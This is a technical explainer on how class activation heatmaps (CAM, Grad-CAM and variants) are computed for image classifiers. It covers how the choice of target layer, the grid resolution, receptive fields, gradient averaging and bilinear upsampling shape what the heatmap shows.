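# Target layer choice and spatial resolution in class activation heatmaps

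## How a class activation heatmap is computed and what sets its resolution

A class activation heatmap shows which parts of an image a classifier used to score one class, such as "cat" or "bicycle". The classifier is a convolutional neural network, which turns the image's pixels into one score per class through a long series of simple filtering steps, with filters learned from labelled examples. The score doesn't show where in the image the evidence is, so the heatmap adds a coloured overlay, usually red where the evidence for the class is strong and blue where it is weak or absent.

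People often use class activation heatmaps to check whether a network gets the right answers for the right reasons. In a small test described in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) put a white square in the top-left corner of every car picture in a training set of cats and cars. The resulting network was right 98% of the time when the square was present at test time and 63% when it was absent. The heatmap's peak fell inside the square on every marked image for this network, but on none for a second network trained without the square.

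Most of the field builds on two methods. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping, or CAM. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended it to networks that CAM could not handle. Both methods produce a coarse grid of numbers, often 14 by 14 or 7 by 7, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. The grid is coarse because of how the network is built.

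### From pixels to a class score

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across them. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights because it spans all three colours. Sliding the filter over the whole image produces one new grid, called a feature map or channel. A large number in a cell of this grid means that the filter's pattern is present at that place. A layer has many filters, each producing its own channel, and the next layer takes these channels as its input.

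A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows each convolution and replaces every negative number with zero. Without a step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger one. The network also has occasional pooling layers, which shrink the grid by summarising small windows of it. Max pooling with a 2 by 2 window that moves two cells at a time keeps the largest of every four numbers and halves each side of the grid.

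How much any layer shrinks its input follows from four quantities. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the rule for an input $i$ cells wide, a filter or window $k$ cells wide that moves $s$ cells at a time, and a border of $p$ added zeros on each side:

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

A 3 by 3 filter with a step of 1 and a border of 1 keeps a row of 224 cells at 224, while a 2 by 2 pooling window with a step of 2 and no border reduces it to 112. The stride of a feature map is the number of image pixels between the centres of two adjacent cells, and it equals the product of the steps of the layers leading to that map.

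The end of the network condenses the last channels into one number per class, the class score $y^c$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, but Cai (2025) points out in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that Grad-CAM typically uses the score before the softmax. For any cell of any channel, the gradient of the class score is the rate at which the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all cells of a layer.

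### CAM and Grad-CAM

CAM needs a network with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling reduces each channel to its mean, and the class score is a weighted sum of those means. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $k$, $w^c_k$ for the learned weight between channel $k$ and class $c$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid. Then

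$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The second form is the first with the two sums swapped, and the inner sum is now a quantity with a location:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

This grid is the class activation map. Its cells add up to the class score, apart from the constant $1/Z$, so the map exactly divides the score among the positions of the last grid. The method requires the network to have this special ending. Many networks of the time ended with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input and the spatial layout is lost. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

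Grad-CAM gets its channel weights from gradients instead, and so works on an unaltered network. The user picks a class and a target layer, the layer whose channels will make up the map. By default this is the last convolutional layer, where the channels are most closely tied to whole objects and their parts. A forward pass produces the channels of the target layer and the class score. A backward pass from that score, stopped at the target layer, gives a gradient for every cell of every channel. The method averages the gradients of each channel into a single weight:

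$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the channels with those weights and applies a ReLU to the result:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right)$$

Software rescales $L^c$ to a fixed range, enlarges it to the size of the image, and lays it over the image in colour. The enlargement usually uses bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells.

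Suppose, as a toy example, that the target layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. The first channel responds to pointed ears and has values 4 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The second responds to floppy ears and has values 0 and 3 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. For the class "cat", the first channel's four gradients are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which average to a weight of 0.5, and the second channel's gradients average to −1. The weighted sum of the channels is 2 and −3 in the top row and 0.5 and −1 in the bottom row. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving 2 and 0.5 in the left column. If the weights for "dog" are −0.5 and 1, the same two channels give a map with 3 and 1 in the right column and zeros in the left. A heatmap that changes with the class in this way is called class-discriminative.

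The ReLU sets cells with a negative sum to zero, and these cells tend to belong to other objects in the picture. To test the effect of keeping them, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest hot region of each map for images from ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, and compared it with boxes drawn by people. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%.

On a network with the ending that CAM requires, Grad-CAM and CAM produce the same map except for the effect of Grad-CAM's ReLU. The gradient of the score is then $w^c_k / Z$ at every cell of channel $k$, so its average equals the CAM weight up to a constant factor, which the rescaling for display removes. In other networks, or at earlier layers, the gradients within one channel can differ from cell to cell, as they did in the toy case, but Grad-CAM averages them into a single weight for the whole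 channel. All the location information in a Grad-CAM map therefore comes from the channels $A^k$, and the gradients only determine how much each channel contributes.

### How the grid shrinks

The map is a weighted sum of the target layer's channels, so it has as many cells as one channel. Two widely used networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both take images of 224 by 224 pixels but shrink the grid at different points. VGG-16, from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), has thirteen convolutional layers in five stages. All its filters are 3 by 3 with a stride of 1 and padding of 1, so the convolutions keep the grid the same size, and the max pooling after each stage halves its height and width. ResNet-50, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), shrinks the grid sooner. Its first convolution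 and the pooling layer after it each have a stride of 2, and the grid is halved again at the start of each of the last three stages.

| Cells per side | Cells in the map | Stride (pixels) | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 50,176 | 1 | stage 1 (conv1) | – |
| 112 | 12,544 | 2 | stage 2 (conv2) | first convolution |
| 56 | 3,136 | 4 | stage 3 (conv3) | conv2_x |
| 28 | 784 | 8 | stage 4 (conv4) | conv3_x |
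| 14 | 196 | 16 | stage 5 (conv5) | conv4_x |
| 7 | 49 | 32 | after the last pooling | conv5_x |

Shrinking the grid offsets the computation added by the extra channels that later layers need. He and colleagues double the number of filters whenever the grid halves, which keeps the computation per layer about constant. The smaller grid does little harm to classification, which requires identifying the object but not outlining it.

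Zhou and colleagues called the grid size of the last convolutional layer the mapping resolution, and they raised it in GoogLeNet by removing the final layers, so that the last grid had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The share of images for which none of five guesses had both the right class and an accurate enough bounding box fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the altered network classified images less accurately (13.2% error against 11.3%). They attributed the original network's weaker boxes to its low mapping resolution. That is probably right, but they also added a new convolutional layer and retrained the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution.

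Even a 14 by 14 grid can be too coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues show a failure in which the VGG-16 map misses some very thin bicycles, and they suggest the grid as a possible cause. With a stride of 16 pixels, a bicycle frame a few pixels wide fills only a small part of any cell it crosses.

### How much of the image one cell depends on

The stride gives the spacing of the cells. It does not give the area of the image that feeds into each of them, which is much larger. That area is the cell's receptive field: the region of the image that can affect the number in the cell. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, compute its width layer by layer:

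$$R_k = R_{k-1} + (f_k - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} s_i, \qquad R_0 = 1$$

Here $f_k$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $k$ and $s_i$ is the step of layer $i$. The product is the stride of the grid that enters layer $k$. A filter $f_k$ cells wide reaches $f_k - 1$ cells further than a single cell does, and each of those extra cells lies one stride further along in the image. The same 3 by 3 filter therefore widens the receptive field more and more as the grid gets coarser. For VGG-16 the sum runs as follows:

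- In stage 1 the stride is 1 and each convolution adds 2 pixels: 3, then 5. Pooling adds 1, for 6.
- In stage 2 the stride is 2 and each convolution adds 4: 10, then 14 at conv2_2. Pooling adds 2, for 16.
- In stage 3 the stride is 4 and each convolution adds 8: 24, 32, then 40 at conv3_3. Pooling adds 4, for 44.
- In stage 4 the stride is 8 and each convolution adds 16: 60, 76, then 92 at conv4_3. Pooling adds 8, for 100.
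- In stage 5 the stride is 16 and each convolution adds 32: 132, 164, then 196 at conv5_3.

*Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists the same values for every layer of this network, and *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* (2015) lists them for the layers its edge detector uses.

At conv5_3, the usual target layer of VGG-16, neighbouring cells lie 16 pixels apart, but each can depend on a square 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. The squares of two neighbours overlap by 180 pixels. For the last grid of ResNet-50, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image, so a single cell can draw on practically the whole picture. The heatmap formula alone therefore does not establish that a hot cell over a dog's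 ear reflects evidence from the ear.

In practice, a cell depends mainly on a smaller area than those widths suggest. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the cell more than pixels at its edge because many more paths through the network connect them to it. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that this influence roughly follows a bell curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical area. They call this smaller region the effective receptive field, though Le and Borji use the same term for the full one. Drawing each cell over the centre of its receptive field is therefore reasonable, but the evidence comes from a patch wider than the cell, with influence fading towards the patch's edges.

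The last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 cells, about 100,000 numbers, and the weighted sum reduces them to 49. The displayed heatmap has 50,176 pixels, or 1,024 for each of those 49 numbers. Published heatmaps often show smooth contours, and some show single whiskers or stripes. A 7 by 7 map is too coarse to contain these details, so they must be introduced elsewhere, which raises the question of whether they come from the model's computation or from the image.

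## What is gained and lost by choosing an earlier layer

The most direct way to get a finer heatmap is to compute it at an earlier layer. The Grad-CAM formula can be applied at any convolutional layer, since each one has channels and gradients. In ResNet-50, each stage gives a map with four times as many cells as the stage after it. However, maps from earlier layers are usually worse at picking out the object, and most published heatmaps still come from the last convolutional layer.

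### The case for the last layer

Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between class information and spatial detail. Later convolutional layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, which are better evidence of the class than edges or colours. The fully connected layers that follow in networks such as VGG-16 lose the spatial layout.

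Their evidence came from example images. In VGG-16 and in AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, maps for the class "tiger cat" got steadily worse at convolutional layers closer to the image. In a ResNet with 200 layers, maps for cats and boxer dogs marked the right animal when made from the last stage, but not when made from earlier stages, which have finer grids. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers showed a similar trend. In a 200-layer ResNet inside a system that answers questions about images, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the grid shrinks.

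The design of a ResNet probably explains this pattern. Each block adds its result to its input, so neighbouring blocks within a stage tend to have similar channels and gradients. Between stages, the grid shrinks, the number of channels grows, and the network can no longer pass the channels on unchanged. These changes happen at the same step, so the images don't show which one ruins the map.

These are comparisons by eye on a handful of images, with no score for each layer. *DeepMerge* (Ćiprijanović, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison with a small network that separates merging galaxies from others. On its one example, the map improved from the first convolutional layer (75 by 75 cells) to the third (18 by 18).

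Lee, Kim and colleagues measured the decline in *Relevance-CAM*, using 2,000 ImageNet photos that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They scored each map by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the map's hot region and a box around the object, divided by the total area the two cover. Grad-CAM scored 0.34 at the last stage and 0.22, 0.18 and 0.12 at successively earlier stages. In a second test, they kept only the hottest half of each image's pixels, and the probability of the class fell by an average of 23% with maps from the last stage and 75% with maps from two stages earlier.

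### Early features are not specific to a class

One cause of the decline is that early channels respond to local features. At conv3_3 in VGG-16, a cell's receptive field is 40 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. The cell can respond to a stripe or a patch of fur, but usually not to a whole cat, and stripes also occur on cushions, shirts and zebras. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise explain their own results by noting that shallow layers have small receptive fields and pick up local features that matter mainly to the next layers.

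Information about the class enters an early map through the channel weights. If stripes raise the "tiger cat" score overall, a channel that responds to stripes gets a positive weight. But Grad-CAM has only one weight per channel, so it applies the same weight to every stripe in the image, and a striped cushion beside the cat lights up too.

### Averaging the gradient loses position

The gradient has a separate value for every cell, so it could often distinguish the cat from the cushion. Grad-CAM discards this information when it averages the gradient over the channel.

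At the last layer of a ResNet, averaging the gradient does no harm, because the network has the ending that CAM requires and the gradient there is the same at every cell of a channel. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that GoogLeNet and DenseNet have the same ending. At earlier layers, more convolutions and ReLUs lie between a cell and the score, so the cell's effect depends on its surroundings and the gradient varies from cell to cell.

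Take a single channel that responds to stripes, on a 2 by 2 grid. The cat's flank is at the top left and a striped cushion at the bottom right, and the channel responds equally to both. The stripes on the cat raise the "tiger cat" score, while those on the cushion lower it slightly. With $A$ for the activations and $G$ for the gradients:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

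The average gradient is $(3 + 0 + 0 - 1)/4 = 0.5$, so Grad-CAM produces

$$0.5 \, A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map marks the cushion as strongly as the cat, even though the cushion is evidence against the class. The final ReLU can't correct this, because both values are positive. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would have given 12 for the cat and −4 for the cushion. LayerCAM and other methods with position-wise weights are based on this idea.

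The general form shows what the averaging removes. Any gradient can be split into its average $\alpha$ and a remainder $D$ that adds up to zero over the channel. Multiplying cell by cell (written $\odot$) gives

$$G \odot A = \alpha A + D \odot A$$

Grad-CAM keeps the first term and drops the second. In the example, the second term is 10 for the cat and −6 for the cushion, both much larger in magnitude than the 2 that Grad-CAM assigns to each. At the last layer of a ResNet, $D$ is zero everywhere, so dropping the second term changes nothing.

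Averaging can also remove a channel from the map. If the gradients in the example are +1 for the cat and −1 for the cushion, their average is zero, so the channel contributes nothing even though both of its active cells affect the score.

To measure the error, Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling. The class score is then a sum of weights times activations (plus a constant), with a separate weight for every cell of every channel, so the contribution of each cell of the last grid is known exactly. The Grad-CAM maps differed from these contributions for all 20 object classes tested, with average distances from 0.63 to 3.03 across classes and networks. In 250 paired comparisons, crowd workers judged the Grad-CAM region larger than the exact one for most classes. For dogs, 71% of answers were "larger"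 and 14% were "smaller". In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for a lung abnormality, while the position-wise map highlighted the lungs.

All of these errors occurred at the last convolutional layer, so using that layer doesn't by itself make a Grad-CAM map exact. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its convolutions, so its gradients vary within each channel even at conv5_3. Its maps there often look sensible anyway, which suggests that some variation is tolerable. But Draelos and Carin could give no guarantee for such a network, or for an earlier layer of any network, even with their own position-wise method.

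### How much each cause contributes

Lee and colleagues' comparison helps distinguish the effects of poor features from those of poor weights. Their method, Relevance-CAM, also uses one weight per channel, but computes it by passing the class score back through the network rather than by averaging gradients. At each layer, it divides the score among the cells of the layer below according to how much each contributed, until it reaches the target layer. A channel's weight is the total share its cells receive there. The method also subtracts shares that belong to other classes. As in Grad-CAM, all the location information comes from the channels.

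| Stage of ResNet-50 | Grid | IoU, Grad-CAM | IoU, Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2_x | 56 by 56 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| conv3_x | 28 by 28 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| conv4_x | 14 by 14 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| conv5_x | 7 by 7 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With the new weights, the score hardly falls from later to earlier layers, so the early channels of ResNet-50 must contain more information about the object's location than Grad-CAM extracts. In one example, a photo of a tench (a freshwater fish), the three channels with the largest Grad-CAM weights at conv4_x missed the fish, while the three with the largest relevance weights marked it. Lee and colleagues attribute this to gradients that become noisy as they pass back through many layers. One way such noise would distort the weights is through cancelling, as in the stripe example. If the gradient's sign varies from cell to cell, the average is small and a poor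 measure of the channel's importance.

Relevance-CAM's weights helped much less in VGG-16 than in ResNet-50. At VGG-16's third pooling layer, the probability of the class fell by 85% with Grad-CAM's hottest pixels and by 72% with Relevance-CAM's. At conv3_x in ResNet-50, which has the same 28 by 28 grid, Relevance-CAM cut the fall from 75% to 39%. The weights probably help less in VGG-16 because its channels at that point contain less information about the class. Only seven convolutional layers come before the pooling layer, and its receptive field is 44 pixels wide. By the end of conv3_x, ResNet-50 has applied 22 convolutions in sequence, and the receptive field is about twice as wide. The size of the grid is therefore a poor guide to how class-specific a layer is.

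Lee and colleagues conclude that even the first stage of ResNet-50 extracts class-specific features. In an image with a zebra and an elephant, their first-stage map for each class marks the right animal. This is good evidence that the channels can separate the two animals in that picture, but a channel that detects stripes would be enough to do so without being specific to zebras. Their magpie picture also suggests that the features may not be class-specific, since the first-stage map marks the bar under the bird as clearly as the bird. The IoU scores don't establish whether the features are class-specific either, because the rectangular boxes include background and a map doesn't score higher for following the object's outline.

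### Choosing a layer in a given network

Common software lets the user choose the layer but suggests the end of the network. The *Introduction* in the documentation of pytorch-grad-cam, a popular package, lists the last block of the last stage for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and the last entry in the convolutional part for VGG and DenseNet-161. The example in Salesforce's *Grad-CAM for image classification (PyTorch)* also uses the last block of ResNet-50.

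For a ResNet, an earlier block in the same stage is rarely a good alternative. All three blocks of conv5_x have a 7 by 7 grid, so moving back one block loses the uniform gradient without adding any cells. The nearest earlier block with a finer grid is the last block of conv4_x, which has 14 by 14 cells. The last block is also the natural choice within any stage, because its features have gone through the most processing at that grid size.

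In VGG-16, users have to choose between the layers before and after the final pooling. Selvaraju and colleagues used conv5_3, which has 14 by 14 cells. In the usual PyTorch version, the convolutional part ends with the max pooling layer after conv5_3, which has 7 by 7 cells. Two people who both report a Grad-CAM map "at the last layer" of VGG-16 may therefore have maps of different sizes, one with 196 cells and the other with 49.

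The 14 by 14 map is finer than the 7 by 7 map, but part of its extra detail comes from activations that had no effect on the class score. Max pooling keeps the largest of every four values in a channel and discards the other three. The discarded values have zero gradients, but Grad-CAM multiplies all four values by the same average weight, so the discarded ones also add heat to the 14 by 14 map. The 7 by 7 map contains only values that were passed to the rest of the network. The 14 by 14 map still contains real information about position, because it includes the location of each largest value.

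The gradient is uniform across cells only for the values that global average pooling takes as input. *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026) takes its map from the final convolution of EfficientNet-B0, a newer, compact network common in medical imaging. In the study's software library, a normalisation step and an activation function come between this convolution and the pooling. The slope of the activation function differs from cell to cell, so the gradient at the convolution does too. Taking the map after the activation function would avoid this without changing the grid.

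Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, need a different target layer. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a normalisation layer in the last block and arranges the patches back into a grid. A plain vision transformer has the same number of patches in every block, so choosing an earlier block doesn't give a finer map.

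### Earlier layers in recent work

Many recent studies keep the last layer, and its grid is detailed enough for some questions. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025) uses the 7 by 7 grid of ResNet-50 for chest X-rays of children, on the grounds that it captures high-level signs of disease and keeps enough spatial detail. This is reasonable when the disease affects a large part of a lung. The acne study uses its map only to check whether the heat falls on the cheeks, forehead and chin or on hair and background, which doesn't require outlining individual spots.

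The grid becomes a problem when the finding is small. *Edge-Deployable Lightweight Deep Learning for Hypertensive Retinopathy Grading from En-Face OCT*, a 2026 study of retinal scans, notes that one cell of its 7 by 7 map covers 32 by 32 pixels. In three-dimensional scans, a lesion may fill only a few voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels), and the 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* considers maps from the last layer too coarse to locate such lesions precisely. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give the example of a dermatologist who needs to see whether the border of a mole is irregular, which a heatmap that marks only the mole's general area cannot show.

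In *MalariAI*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few numerical tests of layer choice for small images. Their EfficientNet-B0 classifies 64 by 64 pixel crops, each centred on one blood cell, so the last layer's grid is only about 2 by 2. They used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that takes a weighted average of the gradients but still gives each channel a single weight. For each crop, they measured the share of the heat that fell inside a tight box around the blood cell. The box fills about 83.4% of the crop, so evenly spread heat would get that score.

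At the last layer the score was 83.43%, against 83.40% expected by chance, so the map contained practically no information about where the blood cell was. Only one of the four earlier blocks tested clearly beat chance. It has a 4 by 4 grid and scored 88.3% over 326 correctly classified parasite images. The block just before it has the same grid but gave no such improvement. A finer grid therefore helped only with sufficiently developed features, which fits the explanation that early features carry too little information about the class.

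Apurba and colleagues chose the block using the same score they then reported, which tends to make the chosen block look better than it is, although the margin is too consistent across the four parasite stages to come from that choice alone. The box surrounds the whole blood cell, not just the parasite inside it, so the score can confirm that the heat avoids the empty border of the crop but not that the classifier relied on the parasite.

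Other studies chose an earlier layer by looking at the maps. *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes*, a 2026 study of retinal photographs and scans, chose the third convolutional layer because the earliest layers lacked meaningful content and the deepest were too coarse. Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath (2025), in *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures*, averaged the maps from the second-to-last and third-to-last layer groups of ResNet-50 for breast ultrasound and knee MRI. Their count appears to include the final pooling, which would make these groups conv5_x and conv4_x. In one ultrasound image the heat was stronger along the edges of the lesion, which they found encouraging because doctors use rough edges as a sign of cancer. They did not test numerically whether the network used those edges.

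Choosing a layer by eye can also make the argument circular. *Explainable AI for Image-Based Auxiliary Assessment of Radiation Pneumonitis*, a 2026 study of lung damage after radiotherapy, compared the maps from all convolutional layers of its network. It favoured layers whose heat lay mainly in the chest and lungs, avoided the background and matched suspected damage on the scan. If researchers pick a layer because its heat falls on the lungs, its map is weak evidence that the network relies on the lungs. If the network relied on a marker in the corner of the scan, the researchers could miss this because they would reject the layer whose map showed the marker. The retinal study switched to a neighbouring layer or to LayerCAM when Grad-CAM gave no interpretable map, and it marks each of these cases in the captions.

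Choosing the layer by a fixed rule, before anyone sees the maps, avoids this problem. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife in aerial photographs, keeps to the last convolutional block of its detector even though the animals are often small. To get more precise maps from that block, it replaces Grad-CAM's averaging with position-wise weights.

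## What happens when a coarse map is enlarged to the image

Software enlarges a coarse map by using a fixed formula to compute each heatmap pixel from the map's few cells. The formula doesn't use the photo or the network, so the same cell values give the same heatmap over any picture. If a smooth contour seems to follow a dog's back, any match finer than the grid is a coincidence.

### Nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation

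PyTorch, a popular software library for neural networks, offers several such formulas in its resizing function, *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*. The default is nearest-neighbour interpolation, which gives each pixel the value of the cell whose centre is closest. A 7 by 7 map becomes a grid of single-colour squares, each 32 pixels wide.

Most heatmap software uses bilinear interpolation instead, which blends the four cells whose centres surround the pixel. It blends the upper two cells according to how far across the pixel lies, does the same for the lower two, then blends the two results according to how far down the pixel lies. Suppose the upper cells hold 8 and 0, the lower cells hold 4 and 4, and the pixel lies a quarter of the way across and halfway down. The upper blend is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6, the lower blend is 4, and the pixel gets 5.

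Each blended value lies between the smallest and largest values of its four cells, so bilinear interpolation can't create a new peak between cells. The hottest point of the enlarged map is at the centre of one of the 49 cells or, for a border cell, somewhere between its centre and the edge of the image.

Now take a 7 by 7 map in which one cell, away from the border, has the value 1 and all the others have 0. Nearest-neighbour interpolation draws it as a square 32 pixels wide. With bilinear interpolation, the value at a distance of $d$ pixels from the cell's centre, along its row or column, is

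$$v(d) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|d|}{32}\right)$$

The graph of this function is a tent that falls to zero at the neighbouring centres, 32 pixels away on either side, so it is 64 pixels wide at the base and 32 at half its height. Selvaraju and colleagues drew their bounding boxes around the largest region above 15% of the map's maximum. The tent drops to 15% at 0.85 × 32 = 27.2 pixels from the centre, so the box is about 54 pixels wide and has nearly three times the area of the cell.

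A hot spot away from the border cannot produce a smaller box on this grid, however small the object is. Selvaraju and colleagues used the 14 by 14 grid of VGG-16, which halves all these widths, so the smallest box is about 27 pixels wide.

In two dimensions, the interpolated value is the product of a horizontal tent function and a vertical one. Its contour lines are nearly diamond-shaped close to the peak, and creases run outwards from the centre along the row and the column. A diamond of heat on an object therefore reflects the interpolation formula. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) attributes cross and rhombus patterns in Grad-CAM pictures to bilinear interpolation.

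### Where the cells land on the image

Interpolation also needs a rule for where the cells lie on the image. PyTorch has an option for this called `align_corners`. With the option off, each cell stands for a block of 32 pixels and its value sits in the middle of the block. With the option on, the centres of the outermost cells move to the outermost pixels, and the other cells spread out evenly between them. For a pixel in column $x$, counting from 0, the position $s$ on the grid is

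$$s_{\text{off}} = \left(x + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{7}{224} - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad s_{\text{on}} = x \, \frac{6}{223}$$

Solving for $x$ at $s = 0, 1, \dots, 6$ gives the pixel at which each cell's value appears. These pixels are 32 apart with the option off and about 37 apart with it on. Turning the option on leaves the middle cell in place and moves the others outwards by up to 15.5 pixels, about half a cell.

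| Column of cells | Option off | Option on | Receptive field centre, VGG-16 | Receptive field centre, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 0 | 15.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 37.2 | 47.5 | 34 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 74.3 | 79.5 | 66 |
| 4 | 111.5 | 111.5 | 111.5 | 98 |
| 5 | 143.5 | 148.7 | 143.5 | 130 |
| 6 | 175.5 | 185.8 | 175.5 | 162 |
| 7 | 207.5 | 223 | 207.5 | 194 |

Programmers generally advise leaving `align_corners` off. torchsample's documentation page *About Align Corners* calls this proper and generally better. In the forum thread *What we should use align_corners = False*, one user traced a spatial bias in an image-to-image network to having the option on, because the shift it causes varies with location.

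A sensible test for a heatmap is whether the rule puts each cell over the centre of its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a formula for that centre, which for the first cell is $(r-1)/2 - P$, where $r$ is the width of the receptive field and $P$ is the total left-hand padding of all layers, converted to image pixels. In VGG-16 after the last pooling, $r$ is 212 and $P$ is 90, so the first centre is at pixel 15.5, exactly where the cell appears with the option off.

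Neither setting places ResNet-50's cells correctly. The article measures the version in TensorFlow, another software library, where $r$ is 483 and $P$ is 239, so the first centre is at pixel 2. With the option off, every cell appears 13.5 pixels too far right and down. With it on, the error grows from 2 pixels at the left edge to 29 at the right. TensorFlow's old default, which put the cells at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on, would be the closest match. The torchsample page lists that rule as a mistake because it shifts pictures up and to the left.

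An offset of 13.5 pixels is less than half a cell and rarely changes which object looks hot. It matters more when someone compares the heat with a small lesion or an object's edge. In ResNet-50, the cell centres are only a rough guide to location because its receptive fields are wider than the image.

### A cell's position is not the region it depends on

Even a well-placed cell covers a much smaller area of the image than the area its value depends on. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which this difference is easy to calculate. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, so that the 14 by 14 grid feeds directly into the first fully connected layer, and fixed at zero all of that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of the grid. As a result, only the top five rows can affect the class score. After training on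 ImageNet, the network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the fixed zeros.

The wall hides only 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, because the cells above the wall have receptive fields that reach far below it. If each row of cells stood for only its own 16 rows of pixels, the wall would hide 9 × 16 = 144 rows, or 64%.

The 54 follows from the receptive field of 196 pixels at the last convolutional layer. Each of the thirteen convolutions adds a border one cell wide, and a border counts for more image pixels the coarser the grid is. In total the padding at the top comes to

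$$2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 8 + 3 \cdot 16 = 90 \text{ pixels}$$

The receptive field of the first row of cells therefore starts 90 pixels above the image, and that of each further row starts 16 pixels lower. For the fifth row, the last one above the wall, the receptive field starts at pixel row 4 × 16 − 90 = −26 and ends 195 pixels further down, at pixel row 169. The image ends at pixel row 223, so its last 54 pixel rows, 170 to 223, are outside the receptive fields of all five rows of cells.

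Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made heatmaps for this network. HiResCAM, the position-wise method of Draelos and Carin, multiplies each activation by its own gradient. Every gradient below the wall is zero, so the map is correctly blank in the bottom nine rows of the grid. When bilinear interpolation enlarges the map, the fifth row's contribution peaks at pixel row 71.5 and reaches zero 16 pixels lower. The 136 pixel rows from row 88 down, 61% of the image, are therefore blank, even though changing pixels in the first 82 of them (rows 88 to 169) can change the class score.

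Grad-CAM errs in the opposite direction. Its single weight per channel also applies to the nine rows behind the wall, so it puts heat on pixels that cannot affect the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this error on 100 composite photos, each with one animal in the top 170 rows and another of the same class in the bottom 54. They calculated heat as the square root of the summed squares, then divided the heat in the hidden strip by the heat in the whole map. The ratio averaged 22.7% for Grad-CAM and zero for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging the gradient, which happens before the map is enlarged. The blank band in the HiResCAM picture comes from treating a cell's place on the grid as the area it depends on, and no choice of channel weights would remove it.

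The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the worst case, in which the receptive field is so much larger than the cell drawn on the image that the pixel responsible for the prediction may get no heat.

### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

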